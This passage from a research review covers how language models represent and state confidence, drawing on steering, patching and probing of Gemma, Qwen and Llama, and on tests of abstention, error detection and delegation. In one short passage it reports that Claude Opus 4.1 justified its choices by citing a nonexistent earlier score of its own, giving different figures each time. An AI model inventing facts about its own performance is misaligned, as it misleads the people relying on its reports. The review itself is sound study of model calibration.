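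This set-up differs from ordinary conversation in two ways. First, the prompt begins with a statement that Gemma will see a question and an answer it gave earlier, and this statement might itself trigger an evaluation. Second, Gemma is reading the answer, not writing it. A model computes the same vectors whether it reads or writes a text, but only if everything before the text is also the same. Gemma had written its answers after a different prompt, which began with the rating instructions. The experiments can therefore show that an evaluation comes before the request, but not that Gemma evaluates every answer it writes.

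### Changing the vector after the answer

To find a direction for confidence, Kumaran and colleagues took 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance". They subtracted the average residual stream for the low ratings from the average for the high ones. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction couldn't just separate right answers from wrong ones. They then added the direction to the residual stream, or subtracted it, at one position and one layer, after scaling it to 6% or 15% of the residual stream's length.

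Adding the direction at the newline raised the ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of Gemma's 62. The same procedure worked best in layers 30 to 35 when applied at the rating position. We would expect this order if the signal forms at the newline and then moves to the rating position. Steering at the control position, the token right after the newline, had no effect.

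The stronger steering pushed the model slightly outside its normal range. The altered vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the originals, whereas 95% of pairs of vectors from different questions had a similarity of at least 0.998. But similar changes at the control token had no effect, so general damage doesn't explain the result.

Steering shows that the newline can influence the rating. To test whether the newline carries enough information to restore a rating, the researchers replaced the starting vectors of all the answer tokens with averages from other questions. Gemma no longer had the answer, and its ratings fell to the lowest class. They then put back the original vector at a single position and layer and measured how much confidence returned:

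recovery = (restored rating − corrupted rating) / (original rating − corrupted rating)

Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the control token recovered none (−1.4%). If corrupting the answer had lowered a rating from 85% to 5%, recovering 24.3% of the loss would raise it to about 24%. Restoring the rating position in the late layers recovered almost everything, as expected, because the vector there directly produces the rating.

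We would expect only partial recovery even if the newline were the main store, because every other position still has the corrupted answer. But we would also expect partial recovery if the newline were just one of several routes. Kumaran and colleagues consider cached retrieval the dominant route but not the only one. The 24.3% figure is better evidence that other routes exist than that cached retrieval is dominant.

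They also tested whether the ratings depend on the newline when the answer is left intact. To do this, they replaced the newline's vector with its average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence questions. This partly disrupted the ratings, again most strongly around layer 25, but the same replacement at the control token did not.

### Swapping confidence between questions

These results don't rule out that the newline carries the answer itself rather than an evaluation of it. To test this, the researchers moved the newline's vector from one question (the donor) to another (the recipient). If the vector contained only the donor's answer, the donor's confidence shouldn't affect the result.

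Inserting a vector from another question might disrupt the model whatever the vector contains. To measure this disruption, the researchers also swapped vectors between two questions with high ratings and between two with low ratings. They used the same 400 recipient questions for high-rated and low-rated donors, and matched donors to recipients on question and answer length so that differences in length couldn't produce the effect.

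Low-rated donors lowered the confidence of high-rated recipients by more than high-rated donors did, and high-rated donors raised the confidence of low-rated recipients. The effect peaked at layer 26, and the control token again showed no effect. The newline therefore carries information related to confidence that applies across questions. We can't tell from the swaps what this information is, and it could partly be a sign that the question is easy or its subject is familiar.

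### Following the signal through attention

To trace how information reaches the confidence rating, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention between chosen token positions and counted how often the rating changed. They ran this test with the original prompt and with a much shorter one that asked for a digit from 0 to 9.

| Blocked connection | Prompt | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rating position to control token | Both | About 10% |
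| Rating position to question and answer | Both | About 10% |
| Rating position to newline | Short | About 21% |
| Rating position to newline | Long | No more than control |
| Newline to answer | Short | About 20% |
| All later tokens to newline | Long | 20% |
| All later tokens to answer | Long | 70% |
| All later tokens except newline to answer | Long | 40% |

In the short prompt, blocking attention from the newline to the answer had the most effect in layers 22 to 28, and blocking attention from the rating position to the newline had the most effect in layers 30 to 36. So the signal seems to move from the answer to the newline and then to the rating position, much as GPT-2 gathers facts at the last token of a name before moving them to where they are used. Blocking attention from the rating position to the question and answer had no more effect than the control, which is strong evidence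 against the idea that the rating position evaluates the answer from scratch.

The results for the long prompt are less clear. Blocking the direct path from the newline to the rating position had no effect, probably because the signal can also travel through the instruction tokens in between. Blocking every later token from reading the answer changed 70% of the ratings. Letting only the newline read it reduced this to 40%, so much of the information evidently reaches the rating by other routes. The instruction tokens can also read the answer, and they come after the request has begun, so some of the evaluation may happen on request after all, though not at the rating position itself.

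### More than token probability, but more of what?

The stored signal appears to contain more than a simple summary of how probable the answer's tokens were. Kumaran and colleagues computed six such summaries: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance of the tokens' log-probabilities, and the log-probabilities of the first and last tokens. Together these explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and the activations at the newline explained a further 38%.

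The 38% figure comes from layer 40, where it was highest. The rating position takes information from the newline mostly in layers 30 to 36, so some of the information found at layer 40 may arrive too late to affect the rating. The six measures also describe only the answer Gemma gave, not how probable the alternatives were or how often Gemma would give the same answer again.

A second line of evidence comes from the colon just before the answer, whose final vector produces the logits for the answer's first token. If Gemma based its confidence rating on this vector, changing the vector should change the rating. Steering it, restoring it and replacing it with an average all had no effect. A linear probe could predict the rating from it, but explained only about a quarter as much variance as a probe at the newline. This is good evidence that the rating doesn't depend on the state that produced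 the first token. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the answer, because each answer token also helps to produce the next one, and steering at the last answer token did change the rating.

Kumaran and colleagues interpret the stored signal as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. However, any information the ratings add to token probability may have little to do with correctness. The average log-probability of the answer separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the ratings did (an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71). In the later single-author study, Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that token probability could predict. The remainder separated right answers from wrong ones at close to chance level, but it still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer. The stored signal might therefore reflect how ready the model is to commit to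 an answer more than how likely the answer is to be correct.

### Other prompts and models

The signal at the newline also appeared when Gemma gave a number from 0 to 100, and on mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions. On the multiple-choice questions, donors with high ratings raised confidence, but donors with low ratings had no significant effect. This may be because Gemma gave mostly high ratings on these questions.

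Effects in Qwen 2.5 7B also appeared in earlier layers at the newline than at the rating position, but steering had less effect than in Gemma. Qwen rarely used the ends of the scale, so Kumaran and colleagues had to compare answers rated "Likely" with answers rated "Unlikely".

The third model was Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Restoring and swapping the newline's vector shifted the rating, but replacing it with an average had no more effect than the control, so Magistral's rating does not depend on the newline. Probes found information about the rating throughout the written reasoning. The amount increased towards the end, where it was about the same as at the newline. Magistral can presumably get its confidence from the reasoning when the newline is unavailable.

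### Components that inflate the score

A stored signal does not explain why stated scores are so often too high. Zhao and colleagues looked for the cause in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They had each model answer a question and then, in a separate turn, state its confidence from 0 to 99.

The researchers needed a measure that changes smoothly, which a printed number doesn't. They chose six high scores (70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99) and six low ones (0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30) and read the logit of each score's first token at the rating position:

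logit gap = average logit of the high scores − average logit of the low scores

A larger gap means a stronger preference for stating high confidence. Changes in the gap correlated with changes in the stated score, at 0.82 in Qwen and 0.73 in Llama.

Zhao and colleagues then took questions that a model had answered wrongly, replaced its answer with the correct one and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. The model's confidence rose in some cases, hardly changed in others and fell sharply in still others. They kept only the cases where the correct answer lowered confidence, because comparing the two prompts in those cases should isolate whatever had made the model so sure of its wrong answer.

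A control experiment limits what this comparison can show. Asked about Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen had answered "architect", when the correct answer was "politician". The researchers also tried replacing its answer with another correct one ("political leader"), a plausible wrong one ("priest") and an unrelated one ("board game"). Across the selected questions from PopQA, a dataset that covers both little-known and well-known entities, correct replacements lowered the gap by 8.50 on average, plausible wrong ones by 7.71 and unrelated ones by 8.68. The selected questions are therefore ones where the model was more confident in its own answer than in nearly any replacement, correct or not.

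Zhao and colleagues then searched for the components responsible. A model this size has more than half a million connections between components, too many to test one at a time, so they estimated each one's effect. They measured how much the connection's signal differed between the original and altered prompts, then multiplied that difference by the logit gap's average sensitivity to the signal over five steps between the two prompts.

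Removing the 3,000 highest-scoring connections, less than 0.6% of the total, cut the gap by 74% to 79%. In Qwen, these connections ran mainly through MLPs in layers 24 to 35, the last third of the network. In Llama, the important components were two attention heads in layers 13 and 14 and several MLPs from layer 14 onwards. Some early Llama MLPs also scored highly, but removing them individually had no effect.

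The components were largely the same across three question sets, including the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. In Qwen, only about three of the top ten were also among the top ten for producing the factual answer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the stated score comes from a fairly fixed mechanism, which is poorly connected to the computation that recalls facts and may impose high confidence by default.

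### Better calibration without better separation

If these components inflate the score, weakening them should lower it. For the top ten components, Zhao and colleagues computed the average difference between their outputs on the original prompts and on prompts with the correct answer inserted. They then subtracted a fraction of this difference at the rating position for every question, including those the model had answered correctly. The table shows the ECE before and after, using the best fraction they tried in each case.

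| Question set | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.492 | 0.111 | 0.570 | 0.020 |
| NQ-Open | 0.551 | 0.103 | 0.507 | 0.088 |
| MMLU | 0.281 | 0.188 | 0.171 | 0.074 |

The improvements on PopQA and NQ-Open are very large, and the method also worked on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, where ECE on PopQA fell from 0.647 to 0.068. These results confirm that the components strongly influence the stated score. But the new scores may not separate right answers from wrong ones any better, because if a model is usually wrong but states high confidence, lowering all its scores is enough to reduce its ECE.

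The study compared steering with Platt scaling, which passes every score through the same S-shaped curve, fitted to answers already marked right or wrong. A rising curve keeps the scores in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same. Yet Platt scaling reduced Llama's ECE on PopQA from 0.568 to 0.008, a larger reduction than steering achieved.

Zhao and colleagues report the Brier score but not the AUROC. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Poor calibration and poor separation both worsen it. For Llama on PopQA, raising the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 improved ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. Calibration probably improved while separation got worse. Computing the AUROC at each strength would settle this, using only scores the researchers already have.

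### An informative signal behind an uninformative number

Kumaran and colleagues found a graded signal in Gemma, while Zhao and colleagues found a mechanism that depends little on whether the answer is correct. Both findings can be true of the same model. Suppose a model is choosing between one high and one low score. A stored signal adds between −2 and +2 to the logit gap, depending on the answer, and the inflating components always add 10. The gap then varies from 8 to 12. Even at 8, the high score is about 3,000 times as likely as the low one. The model would state high confidence almost every time, although its logits still contained the signal.

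Small models often state nearly the same confidence score every time. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven such models 524 trivia questions and told them to add a confidence percentage after each answer. On average, 91.7% of the scores were 95 or higher. The AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, and token probability barely predicted the stated score. But the scores did reflect difficulty somewhat, since the models' average score on a question had a correlation of 0.50 with how hard the question was.

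The way a model is asked for its confidence also seems to matter. Qwen 2.5 7B, one of Cacioli's models, had given much more moderate ratings when Kumaran and colleagues asked it for a verbal category in a separate step. When Cacioli also tried verbal categories, five of the seven models got fewer than 5% of the questions right, apparently because the instruction to classify their confidence disrupted their answers.

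Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, provide more direct evidence that a signal of uncertainty can be too weak to change the stated score. They gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles about an object hidden in one of three boxes. When the clues left two boxes open, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases if it answered in words, in 27% if it could say "I don't know", and in 80% if it had to rate its certainty from 1 to 5. Tripling the activation of 20 features that promote words like "might" turned 30 of 82 wrongly confident answers into "I don't know". The same intervention changed only one of 241 wrongly confident ratings, because the model already gave the top rating a probability of about 95%.

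On this account, the stated score contains the right signal plus a large constant. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, suggest instead that the score follows the wrong signal. In the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B, they trained one linear probe to predict how often the model would solve a problem and another to predict its stated confidence. Both worked, but their directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04. Removing the ten directions that best predicted accuracy left the confidence probe with at least 96% of its predictive power.

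Unlike with the ratings in Gemma, however, Miao and Ungar asked the model how likely it was to solve a problem it had not yet solved, so it had no answer to evaluate. The separation between the directions for confidence and accuracy also depended on the method. When they compared averages for high and low cases instead of using probes, the two directions had a cosine of up to 0.26.

When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, this cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with assessing confidence. But they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so solving the problem can't have changed the representation, though the request for a solution might have.

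They also used the accuracy probe to correct the stated scores, steering the model until its stated confidence matched the probe's estimate of its chance of success on each problem. This reduced ECE on mathematics problems from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen. The corrected score gets its accuracy from the probe, which was trained on problems already marked right or wrong. The result shows that the activations contain useful information and that steering can make the model state it, but not that the model can turn that information into a score without steering.

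The same caution applies to other papers with this pattern. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that probes on a forecasting model recover well-calibrated probabilities, which the model distorts when it states them. The paper calls this a failure of self-report more than of self-knowledge. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) finds that probes can detect when a computation uses corrupted input, while stated confidence mostly reflects whether the output looks plausible.

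The two accounts make different predictions. If a large constant hides the right signal, the logits of the possible scores should separate right answers from wrong ones much better than the printed number does, and removing the constant should make the number informative. If the score instead follows the wrong signal, the logits should do little better than the number. The Qwen model that Zhao and colleagues studied shows some sign of a separate route for correctness. In the cases they set aside, where inserting the truth raised confidence, the ten most important components were all different from those that inflated the score. They didn't test whether strengthening these components would better separate right answers from wrong ones.

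Training can at least link a model's stated confidence to its internal information. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, started from Gemma 3 4B, whose stated scores had an AUROC of only 0.554, while a probe on the middle layer at the last answer token reached 0.837. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and trained the model to state a confidence based on how many were right. The first attempt, which was preregistered, used only questions whose most common answer was correct, so nearly all of the training examples had high confidence, and the AUROC fell to 0.509.

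When Cacioli put the other questions back, the AUROC on new questions rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same confidence scores in shuffled order stayed at chance. The improved model almost always stated either 5% or 95% confidence, and it was right on 22% of the answers it scored at 5% and 77% of those it scored at 95%. It also answered fewer questions correctly, down from 57% to 50%, so the training had changed the answers as well as the scores.

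## Does a model act on its internal confidence?

A model could contain an accurate signal that its answer is wrong and still give that answer. Researchers have tested whether such signals affect behaviour by giving models options such as abstaining, revising an answer or passing the question to someone else.

### Monitoring and control

Psychologists who study memory treat having an estimate of what one knows and using it as separate abilities. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide mental processes into an object-level, which does the task, and a meta-level, which contains a model of the object-level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level, and control is the flow back, which starts, continues or stops an activity. A student who judges that they haven't yet learned a word is monitoring, and if they keep studying it as a result, they are exercising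 control.

Monitoring and control can each exist without the other. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but can't affect it, and another that acts on a system without getting feedback. Control can also rely on inaccurate monitoring. In an experiment they describe, students studied each item until they were sure they would remember it, then recalled only 49% of the items.

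A probe that predicts from a model's activations whether its answer is correct provides, at most, evidence of monitoring. To provide evidence of control, an experiment must show that the model makes a choice that depends on the signal, and must rule out that something else, such as the difficulty of the question, causes both the signal and the choice.

### Choosing to abstain

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether models use their confidence to decide when to answer. They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions adapted from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The models first had to pick one of four answers. They later saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

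The researchers measured confidence in the first round, so the option to abstain couldn't influence it. They took the probability of the chosen answer's number, after dividing the logits by a temperature fitted on 1,000 other questions. They then modelled the chance of abstaining as

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = a + b · confidence + c · ease

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered each question 20 times with the options in different orders, and ease is the share of those answers that were right. For Gemma 3 27B, a was 2.69, b was −5.57 and c was −0.84. With these values, on a question of average ease (0.66), Gemma should abstain about 34% of the time if its confidence is 50%, and about 9% of the time if it is 80%.

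A model's confidence predicted whether it would abstain, even after accounting for the question's difficulty. In GPT-4o, confidence had a standardised effect of 0.99, about ten times that of each of the other factors, which were difficulty, the question's wording and how easily relevant text could be found on Wikipedia. Once confidence was accounted for, difficulty added little to the prediction for GPT-4o or DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model. Difficulty still mattered for Gemma, but it was measured by GPT-4o's accuracy, which is only a rough guide to which questions are difficult for Gemma.

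Confidence had an effect on abstention ten times larger than those of several weak predictors, but the effect was still not very large. On a scale where 0 means no better than knowing the average abstention rate and 1 means perfect prediction, confidence alone scored 0.106 for GPT-4o, and all the predictors together scored 0.139. GPT-4o also gained little accuracy from abstaining. It declined 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. The researchers tested a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

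### Turning the signal up and down

To test causation, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B. They took 25 questions where it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 where it didn't, all of which it had answered correctly with the abstain option present. They used the difference between the two groups' average residual streams at the end of the prompt as a steering direction. Adding this direction in the middle layers lowered abstention from a baseline of about 28% to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%. The vectors were at most 6% as long as the residual stream, so this steering was much weaker than the steering that forced refusals in the experiments on unfamiliar names.

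The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence between abstaining and answering, and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. The 67% figure is less informative than it seems, because a model that outputs its most probable option abstains exactly when abstaining is more probable than every answer. The gap between those probabilities is therefore almost the same thing as the choice. The researchers also used the probability of abstaining to build the steering direction, so it might represent willingness to answer more than confidence in a particular answer.

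The accuracy figures also suggest that the signal governing abstention contained little information about correctness. With the strongest steering towards abstention, Gemma answered only a third of the questions, presumably those where this signal was highest, and got 59.2% of them right. With the strongest steering away from abstention, it answered 93% and got 53.7% right.

Kumaran avoided part of the problem by building a direction from the confidence that Gemma 4 31B stated before the prompt mentioned abstention. Steering along this direction also changed how often the model abstained. But stated confidence predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness. Across eight pairings of model and question set, the AUROC of ratings on a verbal scale was 0.05 to 0.26 higher for abstention. Token confidence showed no consistent gap between the two.

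### Following a rule about risk

The abstention study also tested whether models can follow an explicit rule. The researchers told each model to abstain if its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. Models abstained more often as the threshold rose, and their confidence from the first round still predicted which questions they would decline.

But the models didn't apply the rule exactly. One extra point of confidence should offset one extra point of threshold, but it offset 1.80 points in GPT-4o, 1.05 in DeepSeek and 0.66 in Gemma. GPT-4o also abstained too readily. With a confidence of 80% and a threshold of only 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer. Gemma hardly ever abstained with the original prompt, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100%.

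Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, got a much more negative result with a different rule. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer cost a penalty and abstaining earned nothing. If c is the model's confidence and λ is the penalty, answering is worthwhile only when

c − (1 − c)λ ≥ 0, or c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 10 and abstaining scores 0, a model should answer only when it is at least 91% confident. If it answered at 76% confidence, it would lose an average of 1.64 points per answer. Yet the ten models tested, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, almost never abstained, even when a wrong answer lost 100 points. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

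Wang and colleagues argue that the models had useful information and failed to act on it. On HLE, a very hard exam, applying the formula to the models' stated confidence would have reduced every model's losses at penalties of 10 or more. But every model would still have scored below zero, the score for always abstaining. The results are therefore good evidence of a failure of control, but weak evidence that the stated confidence was informative. DeepSeek-V3.2 rarely abstained even when it wrote out its reasoning first. This fits a conclusion of the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) that better reasoning doesn't automatically bring better metacognition.

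### Why noticing an error is hard to explain

A model could abstain simply because every answer has weak support. A model's rejection of an answer it has already given is harder to explain if its only source of confidence is the signal that produced the answer.

Such a first-order system could still use a low token probability as a sign that its answer may be wrong, but it would have no sign of its confident errors. It also could not later rate another answer above the one it gave.

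This argument can fail when answers have several tokens, because a model that always picks the most probable token doesn't always produce the most probable answer. Suppose "New" has a probability of 40% and "Boston" 35%, and "New" is equally likely to be followed by "York" or "Orleans". The model will answer "New York" or "New Orleans", each of which has a total probability of only 20%. It could later prefer "Boston" without a separate evaluation, because "Boston" was already the more probable answer.

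*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tests whether something besides token probability predicts which errors a model notices. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions without giving reasoning. The researchers then showed it each question with the answer it had given and asked whether that answer was correct, Y or N. They counted an error as detected when the model answered N.

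Gemma output Y for 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it seldom rejected a correct answer but missed most of its errors. Among the wrong answers, token probability predicted which ones Gemma would reject no better than chance, while stated confidence had an AUROC of about 0.7. This is the strongest evidence in the study against a purely first-order account, since a model that relied only on token probabilities should mostly have rejected the least probable answers.

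### The signal after the answer

Most of the information about the verdict was already present at the newline after the answer, before the model was asked for the verdict. The experiments on stated confidence had found a stored signal at the same position. A linear probe there predicted Gemma's Y or N with an AUROC of 0.986, or 0.958 among wrong answers alone. The best combination of token probability, stated confidence and actual correctness reached 0.908 overall and 0.715 among wrong answers.

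To test whether the model uses this signal, Kumaran and colleagues corrupted the answer tokens in the same way as in the work on ratings. This nearly eliminated Gemma's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The separation between the two groups, d′, fell from 1.17 to 0.09 standard deviations. Restoring the original newline vector at layer 30 raised d′ to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss.

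However, replacing only the newline vector with an average had no effect when the answer was intact. Replacing the vector at the last answer token impaired error detection much more, and replacing both impaired it further. At layer 27, d′ was 0.82 with the answer token's vector replaced and 0.31 with both replaced. The newline can therefore support error detection, but the model doesn't need it, because the answer token carries much of the same information. The restored newline might also contain the answer itself, which later layers could then evaluate. Swapping newline vectors between questions, as in the work on stated confidence, would help to test this.

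### From noticing to correcting

After the check, the researchers asked Gemma what it believed the correct answer was. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, which means about 15% fewer errors. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected in the check, but also 27% of the wrong answers it had endorsed. Because it had endorsed so many wrong answers, the endorsed ones made up more than a third of all the wrong answers it changed.

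About a third of the changed answers became correct, whether or not Gemma had noticed the error. The newline signal predicted only weakly which changes would succeed (AUROC 0.614), while the model's outward signals combined did no better than chance (0.475). The newline signal is therefore much better at predicting whether Gemma will reject its answer than whether it can find a better one.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the signal also encodes whether the model has the knowledge to correct itself. They cite a second experiment that used wrong answers written by GPT-4o, in which the AUROC for successful correction rose to between 0.81 and 0.86. But Gemma had originally answered most of those questions correctly, so a probe could do well just by detecting which answers Gemma knew. The researchers' probes for successful correction also scored close to chance when trained on trivia and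 tested on a task about the logical relation between two sentences, or the other way round.

Some of the gain in accuracy might have come from the reasoning in Gemma's second answers and not from an internal error signal. The original prompt told Gemma not to reason, but its second answers often did contain reasoning. Asking the same questions afresh, with the same freedom to reason but no earlier answer, would measure how much the reasoning contributed.

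### Delegating and trying again

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts tests that psychologists use with animals, which can't report their confidence in words. In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how a teammate did on 50 questions. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming to maximise the team's score. If each would get half the questions right and their errors are unrelated, the team would average 50% if the model delegated at random and 75% if it delegated exactly the questions it would get wrong.

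Ackerman tested 17 models released in 2024 and 2025 and compared which questions they chose to answer with which they had got right in an earlier test. The analysis controlled for topic, question length and other surface signs of difficulty. For models that supplied token probabilities, it also controlled for the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. The remaining correlation between getting a question right and choosing to answer it was never above 0.3. Choices correlated more strongly with the entropy of the original answer, at nearly 0.5 in the best case.

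Surface cues were often at least as influential, and models sometimes used them badly. Several were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes justified its choice by citing an earlier score of its own that wasn't in the prompt, giving it as 22% in one explanation and 64% in others. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 and its teammate did better together than either did alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two question sets.

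The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the earlier test and is told that its previous answer was wrong, whether or not it was, but doesn't see that answer. To avoid repeating it, the model has to work out what it would have said. In the control, the model is told only that its earlier answer was lost. If a model changes 20% of its answers in the control and 50% in the game, it has gained 30 of a possible 80 percentage points, or 0.375.

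The best models changed about half as many answers as they should have. Random guessing, picking implausible options or adding noise could explain some of these changes. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini showed, on both multiple-choice sets, an increase that none of these strategies could explain. Success here didn't follow the same pattern across models as in the Delegate Game, so anticipating an answer may be a different ability from judging whether it is likely to be right.

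### Why the studies seem to disagree

The abstention study describes confidence as the dominant influence on a model's choice, while Ackerman describes its use as limited. They differ partly because the abstention study compared the effect of confidence with that of other predictors, whereas Ackerman compared the correlation with a perfect correlation of 1. The abstention study's standardised effect of 0.99 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.4 with the choice, which is within the range Ackerman found for entropy.

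The studies also controlled for surface cues differently. The abstention study represented the wording of each question with ten numbers, which captured only 23% of the variation in a standard text encoding, so some of the apparent effect of confidence might come from cues the analysis missed. Ackerman also tried a game without a teammate, in which models could pass. This game is more like the abstention task, and choices in it were more closely tied to the model's estimate of how hard the question was for people.

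Another difference is that in the abstention task, "5" for abstaining competes directly with the numbers of the four answers for the same token. If the logit for "5" is 2 and the best answer's is 3, the model answers. If the best answer's logit falls to 1.5, the model abstains. The model can therefore behave as if it had a confidence threshold without any part of it separately assessing confidence. Ackerman tested for a similar effect by having some models choose between answering and delegating before they could give an answer. The link with entropy weakened but generally remained.

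The Delegate Game also gives a model more ways to fail. The model has to estimate its teammate's ability and combine that estimate with its own confidence, which the new prompt may have changed. When models chose to answer a question, their answer differed from the one they gave in the earlier test nearly 30% of the time. In the abstention task, GPT-4o's original choice still ranked highest among the four answers on 82% of the questions.

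The wording of the task probably also matters. GPT-4o abstained on more than half the questions when told it was better to be safe than sorry. But in the Delegate Game, OpenAI's models, including GPT-4o, nearly always handed over too few questions. The same model can therefore look cautious or overconfident depending on how the prompt presents the choice, even if its internal confidence is similar.

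## Do these signals track knowledge, familiarity or consistency?

An internal signal that predicts whether a model will be right may track whether the model has stored the fact. But it may only track whether the name or topic is familiar, or whether the model would give the same answer every time. When a model names the capital of France, all three are true, so a signal that tracked any one of them would seem to track knowledge. The three explanations make different predictions only on less ordinary questions.

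| Question | The model's answer | Signal if it tracks stored knowledge | Signal if it tracks familiarity | Signal if it tracks consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A famous person and an obscure fact, such as the name of Einstein's dentist | Wrong | Low | High | Usually low |
| An obscure person and a known fact, such as a forgotten engineer's one invention | Right | High | Low | High |
| A popular misconception that the model repeats every time, such as Sydney being Australia's capital | Wrong | Low | High | High |

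Consistency is only "usually" low for the famous person because a model that doesn't know the answer may repeat one guess instead of giving many different ones. Claude named the wrong paper for Karpathy in a single attempt, which doesn't show which of these it would do. If the signal tracks knowledge, it should be low for the misconception only if it distinguishes stored truths from stored falsehoods. The cleanest test would be to insert a fact about an obscure person into the model, or erase one about a famous person, and see whether the signal changes.

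### Judging memory from cues

Psychologists have a similar problem with the feeling of knowing, a person's sense that they know an answer they haven't yet retrieved. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites Koriat's 1997 finding that apparent insight into one's own memory can come from cues such as familiarity. The feeling of knowing may therefore not come from detecting the memory itself.

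Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, tested this with arithmetic. Participants saw a series of problems, some of them many times, and had to decide very quickly whether they could recall the answer or would have to work it out. Some later problems combined familiar numbers with a new operation, such as 29 × 32 for someone who had often seen 29 + 32. Participants had no stored answers to these problems, but the more often they had seen the numbers, the more likely they were to think they could recall the answer. Reder and Ritter concluded that an early feeling of knowing doesn't come only from starting to retrieve the answer.

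People can also have a memory without feeling that they know it. *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments* (Schwartz and Metcalfe, 1992) reports two experiments in which participants learned pairs of items and later had to recall one item when they saw the other, the cue. Participants who had already seen the cue in an unrelated task felt surer that they knew its partner, but they recalled it no more often. Generating the partner themselves, instead of reading it, improved their recall without making them feel surer.

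Familiarity may be only the first stage. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, proposed that a cue's familiarity affects the feeling of knowing early, and that what comes to mind affects it later, but only if the cue was familiar enough to prompt a search. Gemma 2 has a loosely similar sequence, in which familiarity latents change how much attention heads in later layers attend to a name.

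In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment similar to the arithmetic one on Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They trained linear probes on the activations at the end of a question to predict whether the model would answer it correctly. They then replaced each question with a sentence that listed only its names and nouns. For example, "Which sport does Michael Jordan play?" would become something like "This text discusses sport and Michael Jordan." They used probes on these sentences to predict whether the model would answer the original question correctly.

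On three sets of factual questions, the probes kept 54%, 74% and 75% of their margin over chance when given the stripped sentences. For example, a probe with an AUROC of 0.80 on full questions would fall to 0.725 if it kept 75% of its margin. Most of the signal was available without the question. This suggests that the probes track familiarity, though the nouns in a short question often reveal what it asks. On GSM1K, a set of school maths problems, the probes did no better than chance on the stripped sentences, presumably because the nouns don't reveal how hard the calculation is.

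### Predicting success before the answer

In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested how far such predictions carry over to new subjects, using six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they took the average residual stream at the end of trivia questions it answered correctly and subtracted the average for those it answered incorrectly. The difference gave them a direction, and they scored each new question by its position along it.

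They compared the scores with each model's stated confidence and with a classifier that had no access to the model's activations. The classifier's only input was an OpenAI embedding of the question's text, and it was trained on the same record of right and wrong answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models. Only the TriviaQA questions resembled the training data.

| Test questions | Model's own activations | Text of the question | Stated confidence |
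|---|---|---|---|
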